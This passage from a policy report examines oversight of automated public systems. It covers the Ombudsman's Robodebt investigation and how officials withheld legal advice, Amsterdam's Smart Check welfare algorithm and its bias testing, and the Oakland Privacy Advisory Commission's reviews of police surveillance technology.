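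The same day, a Social Services official phoned one of the department's lawyers. The lawyer later recalled that the official wanted a legal basis for averaging as a last resort. On 24 January the lawyer advised that this use of averaging was lawful, but said the advice was general and given without details of the data involved. The Royal Commission concluded that this second opinion was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it.

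Meanwhile, the investigators sent Human Services an outline of their report and invited comments. Investigators often do this so that the body they criticise can correct mistakes and respond. One department official told colleagues that they had an opportunity to "effectively co-write the report". He reasoned that the ombudsman's office was short of time and could paste in much of the department's wording. A senior colleague wanted to "take out problem areas", particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness. Another insisted that the office stick to its remit. Their emails show what the officials hoped to do, but not which sentences of the final report they managed to change.

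On 19 February the investigators asked Social Services for any legal advice it had received about averaging, past or present. The department's lawyers thought the request covered both opinions. Policy branch staff first proposed sending only the newer one, then changed their minds and asked for a paragraph explaining why the two did not conflict. On 23 February, after deputy secretary Serena Wilson approved the reply, the department sent only the newer opinion. The lawyer who had written that opinion understood that someone at deputy secretary level had decided to leave out the older one.

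The investigators noticed the gap because Human Services had already given them a ministerial briefing from February 2015, which mentioned that Social Services thought the scheme would need a change in the law. On 24 February they asked for that advice. Social Services then supplied both opinions, saying that the 2014 lawyers had considered a different proposal and that Human Services had since adjusted the scheme to meet their concerns. The Royal Commission found this explanation false. It also found that officials had deliberately withheld the 2014 instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that the proposal was essentially the scheme Human Services went on to run.

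### The report of April 2017

Glenn published his report on 10 April with eight recommendations, including clearer letters, help with finding evidence, more support for vulnerable people and a full evaluation before any expansion. Human Services accepted them all. It had already made several changes during the investigation, such as accepting bank statements as evidence and giving people 28 days to respond instead of 21. The dates are good evidence that the ombudsman's office influenced at least one change. At a briefing on 6 January, the office recommended that the first letter include a phone number for the compliance team, and the letters had one by 20 January.

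The office made much less progress on the calculation. Glenn was satisfied that the debts were accurate on the information available to the department at the time. This finding is much weaker than it sounds, because the warehouse worker's $4,550 debt would also count as accurate by that standard. The department had only an annual total and a wrong employment period, and the software calculated correctly from those.

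Glenn also rejected reports that the scheme had a 20% error rate. He wrote that about 20% of the people contacted had explained the mismatch and turned out to have no debt, and that manual checks had cleared a similar share. That comparison leaves out people who never replied and whose debts were based on averaging alone.

The report nevertheless contained most of the case against averaging. Glenn explained that, by law, income is assessed fortnight by fortnight and that the tax data lacked this detail. He quoted the department's guidelines, which warned that averaging could produce incorrect results. But he did not address whether a debt based on an average was lawful. In a passage about leave pay, allowances and other special kinds of income, he wrote that the rules for calculating debts accurately captured "the legislative and policy requirements", which is easy to read as approval of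 the whole scheme. Even the National Anti-Corruption Commission, summarising events nine years later, wrote that the Ombudsman had found the scheme consistent with legislative and policy requirements.

An earlier draft raised questions about legality, but the office removed them before publication, as InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reported from the Royal Commission's hearings. The Royal Commission concluded that the report's silence and lack of clarity had given the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy", and that the investigation "did more harm than good", in findings quoted in The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. People who wanted the scheme to continue could now cite the report to deflect criticism from advocacy groups, journalists and political opponents.

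Human Services had paused the scheme in January to make improvements, and resumed it after the report. In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) announced "significant progress" on the eight recommendations. Five months later the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. The government then stopped raising debts on averages alone, cancelled existing ones and promised refunds.

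### Deception, caution or weak powers

Officials misled the Ombudsman's office. Three of the six people whom the Royal Commission referred to the National Anti-Corruption Commission faced allegations about their dealings with the Ombudsman. In March 2026 the Anti-Corruption Commission found that one of them, Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It found that the other two had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It did not refer Wilson for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

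Deception was only part of the explanation. Before they published, the investigators had the 2015 briefing, the 2014 opinion and the department's warnings about averaging, and they had written down their own doubts. InDaily reported in March 2023 that Glenn told the Royal Commission the department had withheld key documents, but that he had still doubted its legal advice and should have referred the question to a tribunal. The Royal Commission agreed that he had taken none of the steps open to him to settle the question. It added that he could have published the draft passage on legality even without an answer.

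The reasons for the office's caution are harder to establish. It had accepted the policy from the start and saw its task as examining the implementation, which led it to focus on letters and phone lines. Glenn held the post for only a few months, and Human Services officials thought his staff were under time pressure. None of this proves a motive. "Capture" also seems too strong a word, since the office kept criticising the department and won real improvements, but it stayed silent on the most important question, as the departments had wanted.

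The office's weak powers only partly explain what it published. Social Services' lawyer warned colleagues that the Ombudsman could replace the informal request with a formal notice, and the Ombudsman Act already offered a route to a tribunal. The office's inability to give orders would have mattered later, if Glenn had called the debts unlawful and Human Services had carried on regardless. Even then, claimants and their lawyers could have used his finding to challenge the debts, and ministers could not have presented the report as clearing the scheme. Caution therefore seems the best explanation for what the office published, though the departments' deception made that caution easier to justify.

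The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report* (2023) is an internal paper that the office wrote in July 2023 and that was later released under freedom of information law. It sets out the office's position on the five Royal Commission recommendations that directly concerned it, as input to the government's response, and suggests actions to implement them.

### What changed afterwards

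The most important of those five recommendations was a legal duty to assist. Heads of departments would have to ensure that their organisations used their best endeavours to help an investigation, and individual public servants would have a matching duty. The Royal Commission also recommended giving the Ombudsman another power to obtain information, modelled on one of the Auditor-General's, and preserving the Ombudsman's access to the tribunal when a new body replaced it. A department's lawyers would oversee its responses to the Ombudsman, who would keep a log of communications with the department.

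*Chapter 1* of an Australian Senate committee report describes a bill to create the duty and expand the powers. The National Anti-Corruption Commission wrote in 2026 that the government had since implemented the recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. The Commission considered them sufficient to prevent the same kind of corrupt conduct.

That may be right about deception. Officials with a duty to use their best endeavours would find it harder to justify reading a request narrowly and sending only one of two opinions. But the duty does not help when an ombudsman already has the documents and stays silent. The log comes closer to addressing that problem, because it would let someone check later whether a department had pressed for a passage to be removed.

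The Royal Commission also wanted the government to hear from affected people earlier. It recommended consulting the main welfare advocacy groups before any project that changes the social security system, and asked the government to consider setting up a reference group to report on the experiences of people who receive benefits. Neither the advocacy groups nor the reference group would have the power to delay a launch. The Commission also recommended that departments make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decision systems.

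The office has since become blunter about legality. In August 2025 it reported on the Targeted Compliance Framework, a partly automated system of penalties for job seekers who miss appointments or other obligations. Parliament had changed the law in 2022 to require officials to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling a payment, but the system had not changed to match. The Ombudsman concluded that the government had unlawfully cancelled the payments of nearly 1,000 people. The 2017 report made no such finding, but both reports came after the harm and ended in recommendations.

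### When the documents do not exist

Better access to documents helps an ombudsman only if the deployer has written them. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in a Dutch city that lists its algorithms in a public register. The paper studies Avola, a program that, like Robodebt, follows fixed rules. Avola applies the written rules on welfare eligibility and advises caseworkers, who make the final decision.

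The study had eight participants: four city employees, two researchers from a municipal ombudsman's office and two people from civil society organisations. Six of them added missing bodies, links and complaint routes to maps of the system. The research team merged the maps and then used a method from industrial safety to work out how the checks on Avola might fail.

In one scenario, a claimant complains to the city about a decision, is dissatisfied with the reply and goes to the ombudsman. The ombudsman wants to know how the developer turned the law into software rules. The city hands over its fundamental-rights assessment, which mentions "legal tests" before launch but does not describe them. The ombudsman cannot check whether Avola applies the law correctly, and so may be unable to answer the complaint. The public register would help even less, since it records only that the city carried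 out the assessment. De Troya and colleagues read the assessment and found that the city had not measured Avola's errors and had described them as too marginal to quantify.

This is a model of what could go wrong. The researchers did not observe an ombudsman failing to resolve a complaint about Avola, and a study of eight people in one city cannot show how common the problem is. The participants from the ombudsman's office had reservations about the exercise because they cared more about how a decision affects a person than about how the system works. One thought the register gave only "the illusion of explanatory power".

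When the investigators asked Human Services how many debts under Robodebt were likely to be too high, it could not answer because it had never done the modelling. Dutch municipalities must already cooperate with their ombudsmen, and Australian departments must now assist theirs. Such duties can help an ombudsman obtain a hidden legal opinion, but not the results of a test that nobody ran. An ombuds office for chatbot users would have the same problem unless the deployer had to run and record the tests before launch.

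## Amsterdam's welfare algorithm and the council of benefit recipients

Amsterdam tested its welfare algorithm for errors, which Australia's Human Services department never did with Robodebt. The city also consulted benefit recipients roughly a year and a half before it used the model on live applications, and they told the city to stop. It dropped some of the inputs they disliked and continued the project, then shelved it in November 2023 after a disappointing pilot.

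Journalists could reconstruct the case in detail because the city gave them nearly all the relevant records. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, says in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that it had spent months or years getting such records from other agencies, but that Amsterdam disclosed them at once. Lighthouse then worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The main article is *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which the Pulitzer Center republished. The methods and figures are in Lighthouse's *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

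### What Smart Check was for

When someone in Amsterdam applies for social assistance, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities. Suspicious applications go to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall or turn up at their home. The investigation may also delay the payment. According to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser at the city, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

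The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first check. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and be right more often. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who is overpaid must return the excess. According to one city document, the model would spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

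Smart Check used 15 pieces of information, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It was an "explainable boosting machine", a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a score. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to investigators.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Staff had judged the case worth investigating in more than half of them, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that this judgement was partly subjective. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs a University of Amsterdam lab that the city consulted, pointed out that a model trained on old investigations can inherit the investigators' biases.

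### Who sat on the Participation Council

Article 47 of the Dutch Participation Act requires municipalities to let welfare recipients or their representatives advise on policy at an early stage, with support and the information they need. Amsterdam did this through a Participation Council. The city's ordinance, *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), sets out the council's rules.

The council had up to 15 members. At least a third of the seats were for recipients sitting in a personal capacity. The rest were for organisations that represent recipients, including trade unions, and each organisation had one seat. The council nominated new members, and the city executive (the mayor and aldermen) appointed them using a profile the executive had written. Only the council could start the process of removing a member.

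The executive also had to ensure that recipients who served on the council were not disadvantaged in their dealings with the welfare department. They needed this protection because they lived on money that the deployer paid out. On paper the council was fairly independent, though it depended on the city for an annual subsidy and for its secretary, a municipal employee.

The council's powers were weaker. It could advise on the preparation, operation and evaluation of welfare policy, with or without a request, but not on individual cases. When the city requested advice, the council had four weeks to reply and could take four more. The executive had to weigh the advice "expressly", but the ordinance did not require it to follow the advice or reply with reasons.

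### What the council objected to

City staff presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021. The members remained unpersuaded after two more meetings. "Everyone was against it," said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had helped found the group Women on Welfare in the 1970s. In March 2022 the council advised the city to end the experiment and took no further part in the project.

In its advice, the council raised objections about how to build the system (which inputs to use, what safeguards to add and which errors to reduce) and about whether to build it at all. The table compares the objections listed in *Slimme Check* (2024), on the city's research platform Openresearch.amsterdam, with what the city did.

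| The council's objection | What the city did |
|---|---|
| Inputs such as year of birth discriminate | Removed age and other inputs |
| Processing so much personal data to catch a few irregularities is disproportionate | Took more care to show responsible use of the data, and still scored every application |
| The city uses algorithms on residents without transparency or democratic control | Published an entry in the national algorithm register, and told city councillors in the month set for the pilot to begin |
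| The experiment violates fundamental rights and should stop | Ran the pilot |

The change to the inputs is reasonable evidence that the council influenced the model. The council objected to the use of year of birth, the piloted model did not use it, and Openresearch.amsterdam credits the change to the council's advice. But the team was already trying to avoid inputs that might discriminate, so it might have dropped age anyway.

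The council and the city meant different things by proportionality. The council wrote that only about 3% of applications are fraudulent, too few to justify scoring every applicant. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, treats proportionality as a matter of accuracy, because a better model means fewer needless investigations. This turned an objection to the whole project into a target for the engineers, although even a very accurate model would have scored all the honest applicants.

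*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of disputes over AI systems, treats technical repair and abandonment of a system as separate outcomes. Amsterdam's benefit recipients asked the city to abandon its welfare algorithm, but the city made technical repairs instead.

### Why the city went ahead

Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed. He thought there was "too much emotion" in the group and that members feared another scandal. They had reason to fear one, because the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The cabinet resigned over that scandal in 2021.

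The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte also reviewed the project, and all three approved it. But the data protection officer had no duty to ask what recipients wanted.

The team also thought it could settle the matter by testing whether it could correct any bias in the model. If it could not, the city would cancel the project.

### Finding the bias and correcting it

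The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. To judge whether the model was fair, the city then had to choose which errors to compare. Lighthouse's figures for the original model show how much the result depended on this choice.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
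|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The figures imply that about 47% of Dutch applications and 60% of the others were labelled as worth investigating in the data. When these rates differ between the groups, making one measure more equal generally makes another less equal.

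Amsterdam chose the second measure, the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model tested in May 2022 was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Human caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

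The team corrected the model by reweighting its training data. Among past cases worth investigating, the team gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more, and it did the reverse among cases with nothing to investigate. The model therefore learned from data in which a larger share of non-Western applicants' cases had nothing to investigate.

After this correction, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants in the test data at almost the same rate, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the team had corrected only for nationality. The gap between men and women remained, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

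Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who had informally advised the city on its AI systems for nearly two years, saw the plan in February 2023. He warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and that such biases would be hard to detect. He also objected in principle to judging people's future behaviour from data about the past.

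### The pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check between spring and late summer 2023. Unlike the earlier trial, this pilot could lead to a real investigation.

Accounts differ on what caseworkers did during the pilot. The article republished by the Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says in its methods that the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left no parallel human results to compare it with. The register describes staff checking the applications that the model had flagged, which is closer to Lighthouse's account. If Lighthouse is right, any comparison between the model and caseworkers has to use caseworker figures from before the pilot.

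Lighthouse found that the model led to more investigations, although the city had built it to reduce them. It also found that the model was barely better than the old process at identifying applications that deserved investigation. The model therefore failed even by the city's own understanding of proportionality.

The bias had also changed direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse found that it was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a bias the city had not checked for.

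The model probably flagged too many applicants because more than half of its training cases had been worth investigating, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants. Lighthouse thinks a threshold higher than 0.56 would easily have fixed this. It found the reversed bias harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality, but the gender bias also reversed, even though the city never reweighted by gender.

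Some of the gap may also have been due to chance. Suppose the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A 22% gap would then mean that it wrongly flagged about 98 women, 18 more than the men. Even if the model treated men and women identically, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 15% of the time. With so few applications, the city could not tell whether the model discriminated.

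Openresearch.amsterdam describes the bias analysis in roughly the same way, calling it inconclusive. But it also claims that the model appeared to outperform the old method and reduced false positives, which contradicts Lighthouse. Lighthouse's account deserves more weight because Lighthouse defines its measures and worked from the city's own counts. Those counts are imperfect, since the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

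### What stopped the project

In early November 2023 de Zwart formally recommended ending Smart Check. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot because the city could not be sure of preventing unintended discrimination. The team disagreed, and de Koning wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing.

The pilot gave Groot Wassink his reason for stopping, but politics probably determined how much evidence he needed. He later explained that he would have found a heavily biased algorithm hard to justify and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. After the childcare scandal, inconclusive evidence was enough for him to stop. In a city without that history, the team might well have got its extra year despite the same results.

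The Participation Council's objection seems to have mattered much less. Twenty months earlier, the council had asked the city to stop, but the city kept building. Its opposition may have made politicians more cautious. Openresearch.amsterdam notes that city councillors shared its concerns, but they could easily have developed them independently. Van der Vliet was not surprised by the result, since her group had opposed the pilot partly because of the risk of discrimination.

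A fair argument against giving the 15 advisers a veto is that they speak for recipients but not for taxpayers or other residents, so elected politicians should decide whether to use such a system. But the elected city council did not vote on the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, said it was only "being informed", years after the work had begun. A power to delay would have been enough to force a debate, for example by holding up the pilot until councillors had discussed the March 2022 advice.

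### The officials' case

Amsterdam did much of what critics ask of a deployer. It assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, consulted recipients while it could still change the design, and measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which few organisations do before they automate a task. Rotterdam and the French family benefits agency told Lighthouse that they had never tested their own models for bias. Amsterdam stopped after one small pilot and let journalists examine the failure. It had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

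Stopping also left the old process in place, with its own bias against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, found this difficult and called the outcome "a bit like no decision". Van der Vliet answered that her group had always considered the old process discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with benefits that lag behind prices, the paperwork recipients face and the distrust they encounter.

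The officials' case is weakest on the pilot, which exposed applicants to real investigations after their representatives had asked the city not to run it. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says one can only really establish discrimination once it has happened. But the city could have tested the reweighted model on new applications without consequences for the applicants, as it had with the first version, and might have discovered the reversal that way.

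### Since the pilot

Bodaar said in March 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. By June 2025, the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process. A 2024 draft letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, proposes a pilot that would add random checks to those that staff start on suspicion. This is a good idea because random checks show how common errors are among people nobody suspected, which the data behind Smart Check could not show.

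The city abolished the Participation Council about two months after Groot Wassink announced the end of Smart Check. The executive proposed the abolition on 12 December 2023, and the city council agreed on 24 January 2024. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) cites as the reason an evaluation that found the participation system was not working properly. Nothing in the decision connects it to Smart Check, and the alderman had just done what the Participation Council wanted, though the timing looks bad. The Participation Council no longer existed when city councillors endorsed the end of the project that April.

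For the next year the city consulted recipients' organisations without a formal body. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) then created a successor. The new advisory council has six to twelve members and more practical help, including staff who explain policy and draft its advice as members wish. It is also less independent. The executive chose all the first members, appoints the chair and can remove a member on its own initiative for poor performance or other "weighty reasons". Former members of the Participation Council cannot join, which the city says gives others a turn.

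In October 2025 the city opened the advisory council to people who neither receive benefits nor represent recipients, if the executive considers that they have relevant experience, expertise or ties to recipients. The city wanted broader membership to improve the advice. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijziging van de Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), recipients and their organisations should still hold at least six seats, so others could fill up to half of a full council.

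## Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission and police technology

Oakland, California, gives its Privacy Advisory Commission slightly more power than Amsterdam's Participation Council had, which could advise the city to stop an algorithm but could not delay it. Police who want new surveillance technology must take it to the commission, a board of nine volunteers, before the city council can approve it, and may have to wait up to 90 days for the board's advice. The city council has adopted rules that the commission wrote, and the commission's reviews have exposed police practices that residents knew little about. But the commission has lost both of its major disputes over licence plate cameras.

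### How a protest became a permanent board

In 2013 Oakland was quietly planning to extend a federally funded surveillance network from its port and airport to the rest of the city. The hub, called the Domain Awareness Center, would have combined police licence plate readers, gunshot detectors, facial recognition and more than 700 cameras, including some in schools and public housing. The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model* (2021) describes how residents, activists and the ACLU of Northern California, a civil liberties group, fought the plan around the time Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by US spy agencies. The city council cut the project back to the port and airport and set up a temporary citizens' committee to write a privacy policy for it.

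This group, the Oakland DAC Advisory Committee, recommended a permanent body that could look at the whole city and keep up with new technology. The council created the commission in January 2016. By then, protesters had already won the main fight without a formal representative. The commission was meant to spare residents from organising a new campaign for each new technology.

Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Establishing the Privacy Advisory Commission* (2015) requires at least six of the nine members to live in Oakland. The mayor appoints them, and the council confirms them. Every member must have shown an interest in privacy rights through work, civic activity or campaigning. The ordinance also lists five kinds of background, with at least one member from each where possible and no more than two from any:

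- a lawyer, scholar or activist with expertise in privacy or civil rights
- a current or former law enforcement officer who has worked with surveillance equipment
- an auditor or accountant
- a hardware, software or encryption security professional
- someone with experience of making government more transparent

Members cannot hold elected office or have a financial interest in a company that sells surveillance equipment. The council can remove them only for cause, after a hearing, with at least six votes. This protects them well against dismissal, but they are unpaid, and the city administrator decides how much staff help they get.

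### From proposal to council vote

The commission's main powers come from a surveillance ordinance that the council passed in 2018 and amended in 2021. Suppose the police want to buy a new kind of drone. Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) sets out these steps:

1. Before applying for a grant or inviting proposals from vendors, the police notify the commission's chair, who puts the plan on the next agenda. The commission can support it, object, suggest changes or do nothing.
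2. The police send the commission an impact report and a use policy. The report covers how the drone works, its cost, its likely effects on civil liberties, the alternatives and other cities' experience with it. The policy, which is legally enforceable, covers who may use the drone and for what, how long the police keep the data and who else can see it.
3. The commission recommends that the council adopt, change or reject the policy. If it proposes changes, city staff must present them to the council.
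4. The council votes in public. It can approve the drone only if it has considered the commission's advice and finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal will safeguard civil liberties, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well.
5. Each year the police report on how they used the drone. The commission advises whether to continue, and the council reconsiders its decision.

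The commission can delay the drone only at the third step. If it makes no recommendation within 90 days of receiving the documents, the police can go to the council without one. A vote to reject the drone also ends the delay, because it gives the police the recommendation they need to proceed. The commission can use the delay to demand answers or negotiate changes, but it can't stop a willing council from approving the drone. The council has to make its three findings, but the ordinance doesn't require it to answer the commission's objections.

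If the police already had equipment when the ordinance passed, they can keep using it until the council votes on its policy, so a slow review has little effect on them. But they must stop using it if the commission misses its 90-day deadline and the council then fails to approve the equipment within four meetings. Police can also use unapproved technology temporarily in emergencies and at very large events, as long as they report it afterwards.

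Anyone can sue to enforce the ordinance, and a person the city surveils in violation of it can recover at least $1,000. The city pays the reasonable legal fees of plaintiffs who win.

### What the council accepted and refused

The city doesn't seem to publish how many proposals the commission has supported, amended or opposed, so the commission's influence is easier to judge from individual decisions.

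| Technology | Commission or its members | City council |
|---|---|---|
| Cell-site simulators, from 2016 | Drafted a policy | Adopted it |
| Facial recognition, 2019 | Members proposed a ban | Banned it |
| Predictive policing and remote biometric surveillance, 2020 | Members proposed a ban | Banned both in 2021 |
| Vehicle-mounted plate readers, 2021 | Recommended a two-year suspension | A committee ordered the police to hand over records, and use continued |
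| Flock camera expansion, 2025 | Recommended rejection, 4–2 | Approved it, 7–1, with conditions |

A cell-site simulator imitates a phone mast so that nearby phones connect to it and reveal their location. Oakland's police had used these devices since 2006, but they first explained publicly how they used them ten years later, at the commission's second meeting. The commission then drafted a policy that required warrants and yearly reports. The council adopted this draft, so the commission shaped the written rules, but that doesn't show how officers behaved afterwards.

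Meeting records also show that commissioners proposed the bans. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *May 2 Meeting Packet* (2019) lists a facial recognition ban proposed by the chair, Brian Hofer, and another member, Heather Patterson. The commission's *PAC Sept 3 Meeting Packet* (2020) lists a proposal by Hofer, Patterson and a third commissioner, Henry Gage, to ban predictive policing and remote biometric surveillance. Both prohibitions appear in the 2021 ordinance, which defines predictive policing as using past data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. The same amendments reduced the commission's workload by exempting some police records systems and no longer requiring departments to return with technology that already had an approved policy.

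### The plate readers and the missing audits

The commission had much less success with license plate readers that the police were already using. In 2021 the police had 35 of these cameras on vehicles. The cameras checked each plate against lists of stolen and wanted cars, and the department stored the scans so investigators could search them later. Police credited the cameras with helping find missing people and two homicide suspects.

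The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission had received an impact report and draft policy for the readers by April 2019, according to its *Apr 4 Meeting Packet*. Hofer spent the next two years asking for records of how the police department used the readers. In February 2021 the commission recommended suspending the readers for two years because the department had not produced its annual audits. The council's Public Safety Committee instead told the police to hand over the documents.

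The police returned in August with reports for 2019 and 2020 and admitted that nobody had done the audits for 2016, 2017 or 2018. They also acknowledged keeping scans for two years when their policy allowed six months. Hofer said the reports showed for the first time that the FBI had unrestricted access to the data, which went beyond that policy.

Hofer sued the city in September 2021 as an individual and as head of the non-profit Secure Justice, under the part of the ordinance that lets anyone sue. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2022) for October shows the policy still under review, three and a half years after it first appeared. Throughout the dispute, the department could keep using the readers while the commission waited for information.

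### The Flock dispute

By 2025 Oakland had about 290 license plate-reading cameras from Flock Safety, a private company. The police wanted a two-year, $2.25 million contract that would keep those cameras and add 40 that operators could turn and zoom. The contract would also let businesses and residents connect their own cameras to Flock's online platform.

The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda Packet* (2025) lists a use policy for police "community safety camera systems" on the agenda for 1 May. The commission voted in October, well over 90 days later, so unless the police had withdrawn and resubmitted the policy, they could have gone to the council without the commission's advice. If so, they chose to wait, perhaps because the commission's support would have helped them.

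The commission voted 4–2 against a new use policy that the police needed before they could add private camera feeds, according to Briefly's *Oakland privacy commission doesn't want Flock surveillance system expanded*. Soon afterwards Hofer and another member, Sean Everhart, resigned. Local News Matters reported that they blamed a growing emphasis on mass surveillance at both the council and the commission. The commission's recent vote against the police is hard to reconcile with their complaint, which sounds like an accusation of capture.

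On 18 November the Public Safety Committee split 2–2 on the police plate-reader plan. More than 100 people had signed up to speak, most of them opposed, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025). The Rules and Legislation Committee then sent the plan straight to the full council, although many had expected the police to return to the Public Safety Committee with an amended version. The council approved the plan 7–1 on 16 December, with Carroll Fife opposed, according to Local News Matters' *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (2025).

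Piedmont Exedra reports that the council added stronger safeguards against sharing data with out-of-state agencies and five independent compliance audits over the two years, as proposed by council members Charlene Wang and Rowena Brown. Brown had opposed the plan in committee but then voted for it. The commission may deserve some credit, since these conditions address the kind of privacy risk it had raised. But speakers raised the same worry, and neighbouring Richmond had just shut down its Flock cameras, so nobody can tell how much the commission's vote mattered.

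The police said plate-reader data had led to 98 arrests and the recovery of 32 vehicles and 29 guns since July 2024. They also pointed to a drop in homicides and carjackings after the cameras arrived, though the timing alone doesn't show that the cameras caused it. Janani Ramachandran, a council member who described herself as a sceptic of Flock, said the city needed the system anyway.

The council's vote authorised the city administrator to sign the contract, but the city had still not signed it eight months later, in August 2026. A local reporter who writes as the Oakland Observer says in Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026) that the police confirmed this. The existing cameras were still running, possibly under an older agreement with the state highway patrol, but the expansion that the commission opposed, with new cameras and private feeds, had not happened.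 The reporter did not know the reason for the delay but mentioned speculation about a pending lawsuit. Nothing links the delay to the commission's advice.

### Who can speak for people under the cameras

Oakland chooses commissioners for their expertise and mostly requires them to live in the city. Seattle's Community Surveillance Working Group, which dates from 2018, reserves most of its seats for organisations that serve heavily surveilled groups, such as communities of colour, immigrants and religious minorities. As Kaminski and Malgieri explain, the group writes its own assessment of how each proposed technology would affect privacy and civil liberties, including any unequal effects on marginalised groups. Oakland's commission instead reviews the department's report on its own proposal.

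Residence makes some sense as a qualification for judging plate readers, because they scan nearly everyone who drives past. Oakland's cameras made about 638 million captures in 2025, or roughly 6,000 per camera per day. But some people face much more potential harm than others. Critics of the Flock plan worried most about immigrants, whom federal agencies might trace, and people who come to California for reproductive or gender-affirming care. Some of those visitors live in other states and have no representative in Oakland.

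Seattle's rule makes it more likely that someone taking part knows these risks first-hand, but people in a heavily surveilled group may still disagree about the cameras. Tuan Ngo, a Vietnamese immigrant, told Oakland's council that the cameras protected immigrant businesses from crime. Flock Safety's *Oakland City Council Votes 7–1 to Continue Contract with Flock* (2025) lists Chinatown business owners and the local branch of the NAACP, a Black civil rights organisation, among the plan's supporters. A vendor will naturally highlight its allies, but their support still makes it harder for anyone to claim to speak for immigrants or Black residents as a whole.

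Expertise is the weakest basis for claiming to represent others, but it is probably the most useful quality when the police present a long technical report. Hofer had both expertise and personal experience of police surveillance. In 2019 two sheriff's deputies from a neighbouring county stopped him and his brother at gunpoint because a plate reader had wrongly identified their rental car as stolen. A board can't count on finding many people with both, so it makes more sense to reserve some seats for technical experts and others for organisations that heavily surveilled people already trust.

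### Whether advice is worth having

Clark and Friedman's 2020 national study of police advisory boards raised doubts about the boards. Kaminski and Malgieri link these doubts to the boards' lack of binding power and resources. It would help boards to have technical expertise, so that members can give useful advice, and money to reach the wider community. Clark and Friedman also discuss alternatives, including community meetings and listening sessions, that don't depend on a few people to represent everyone.

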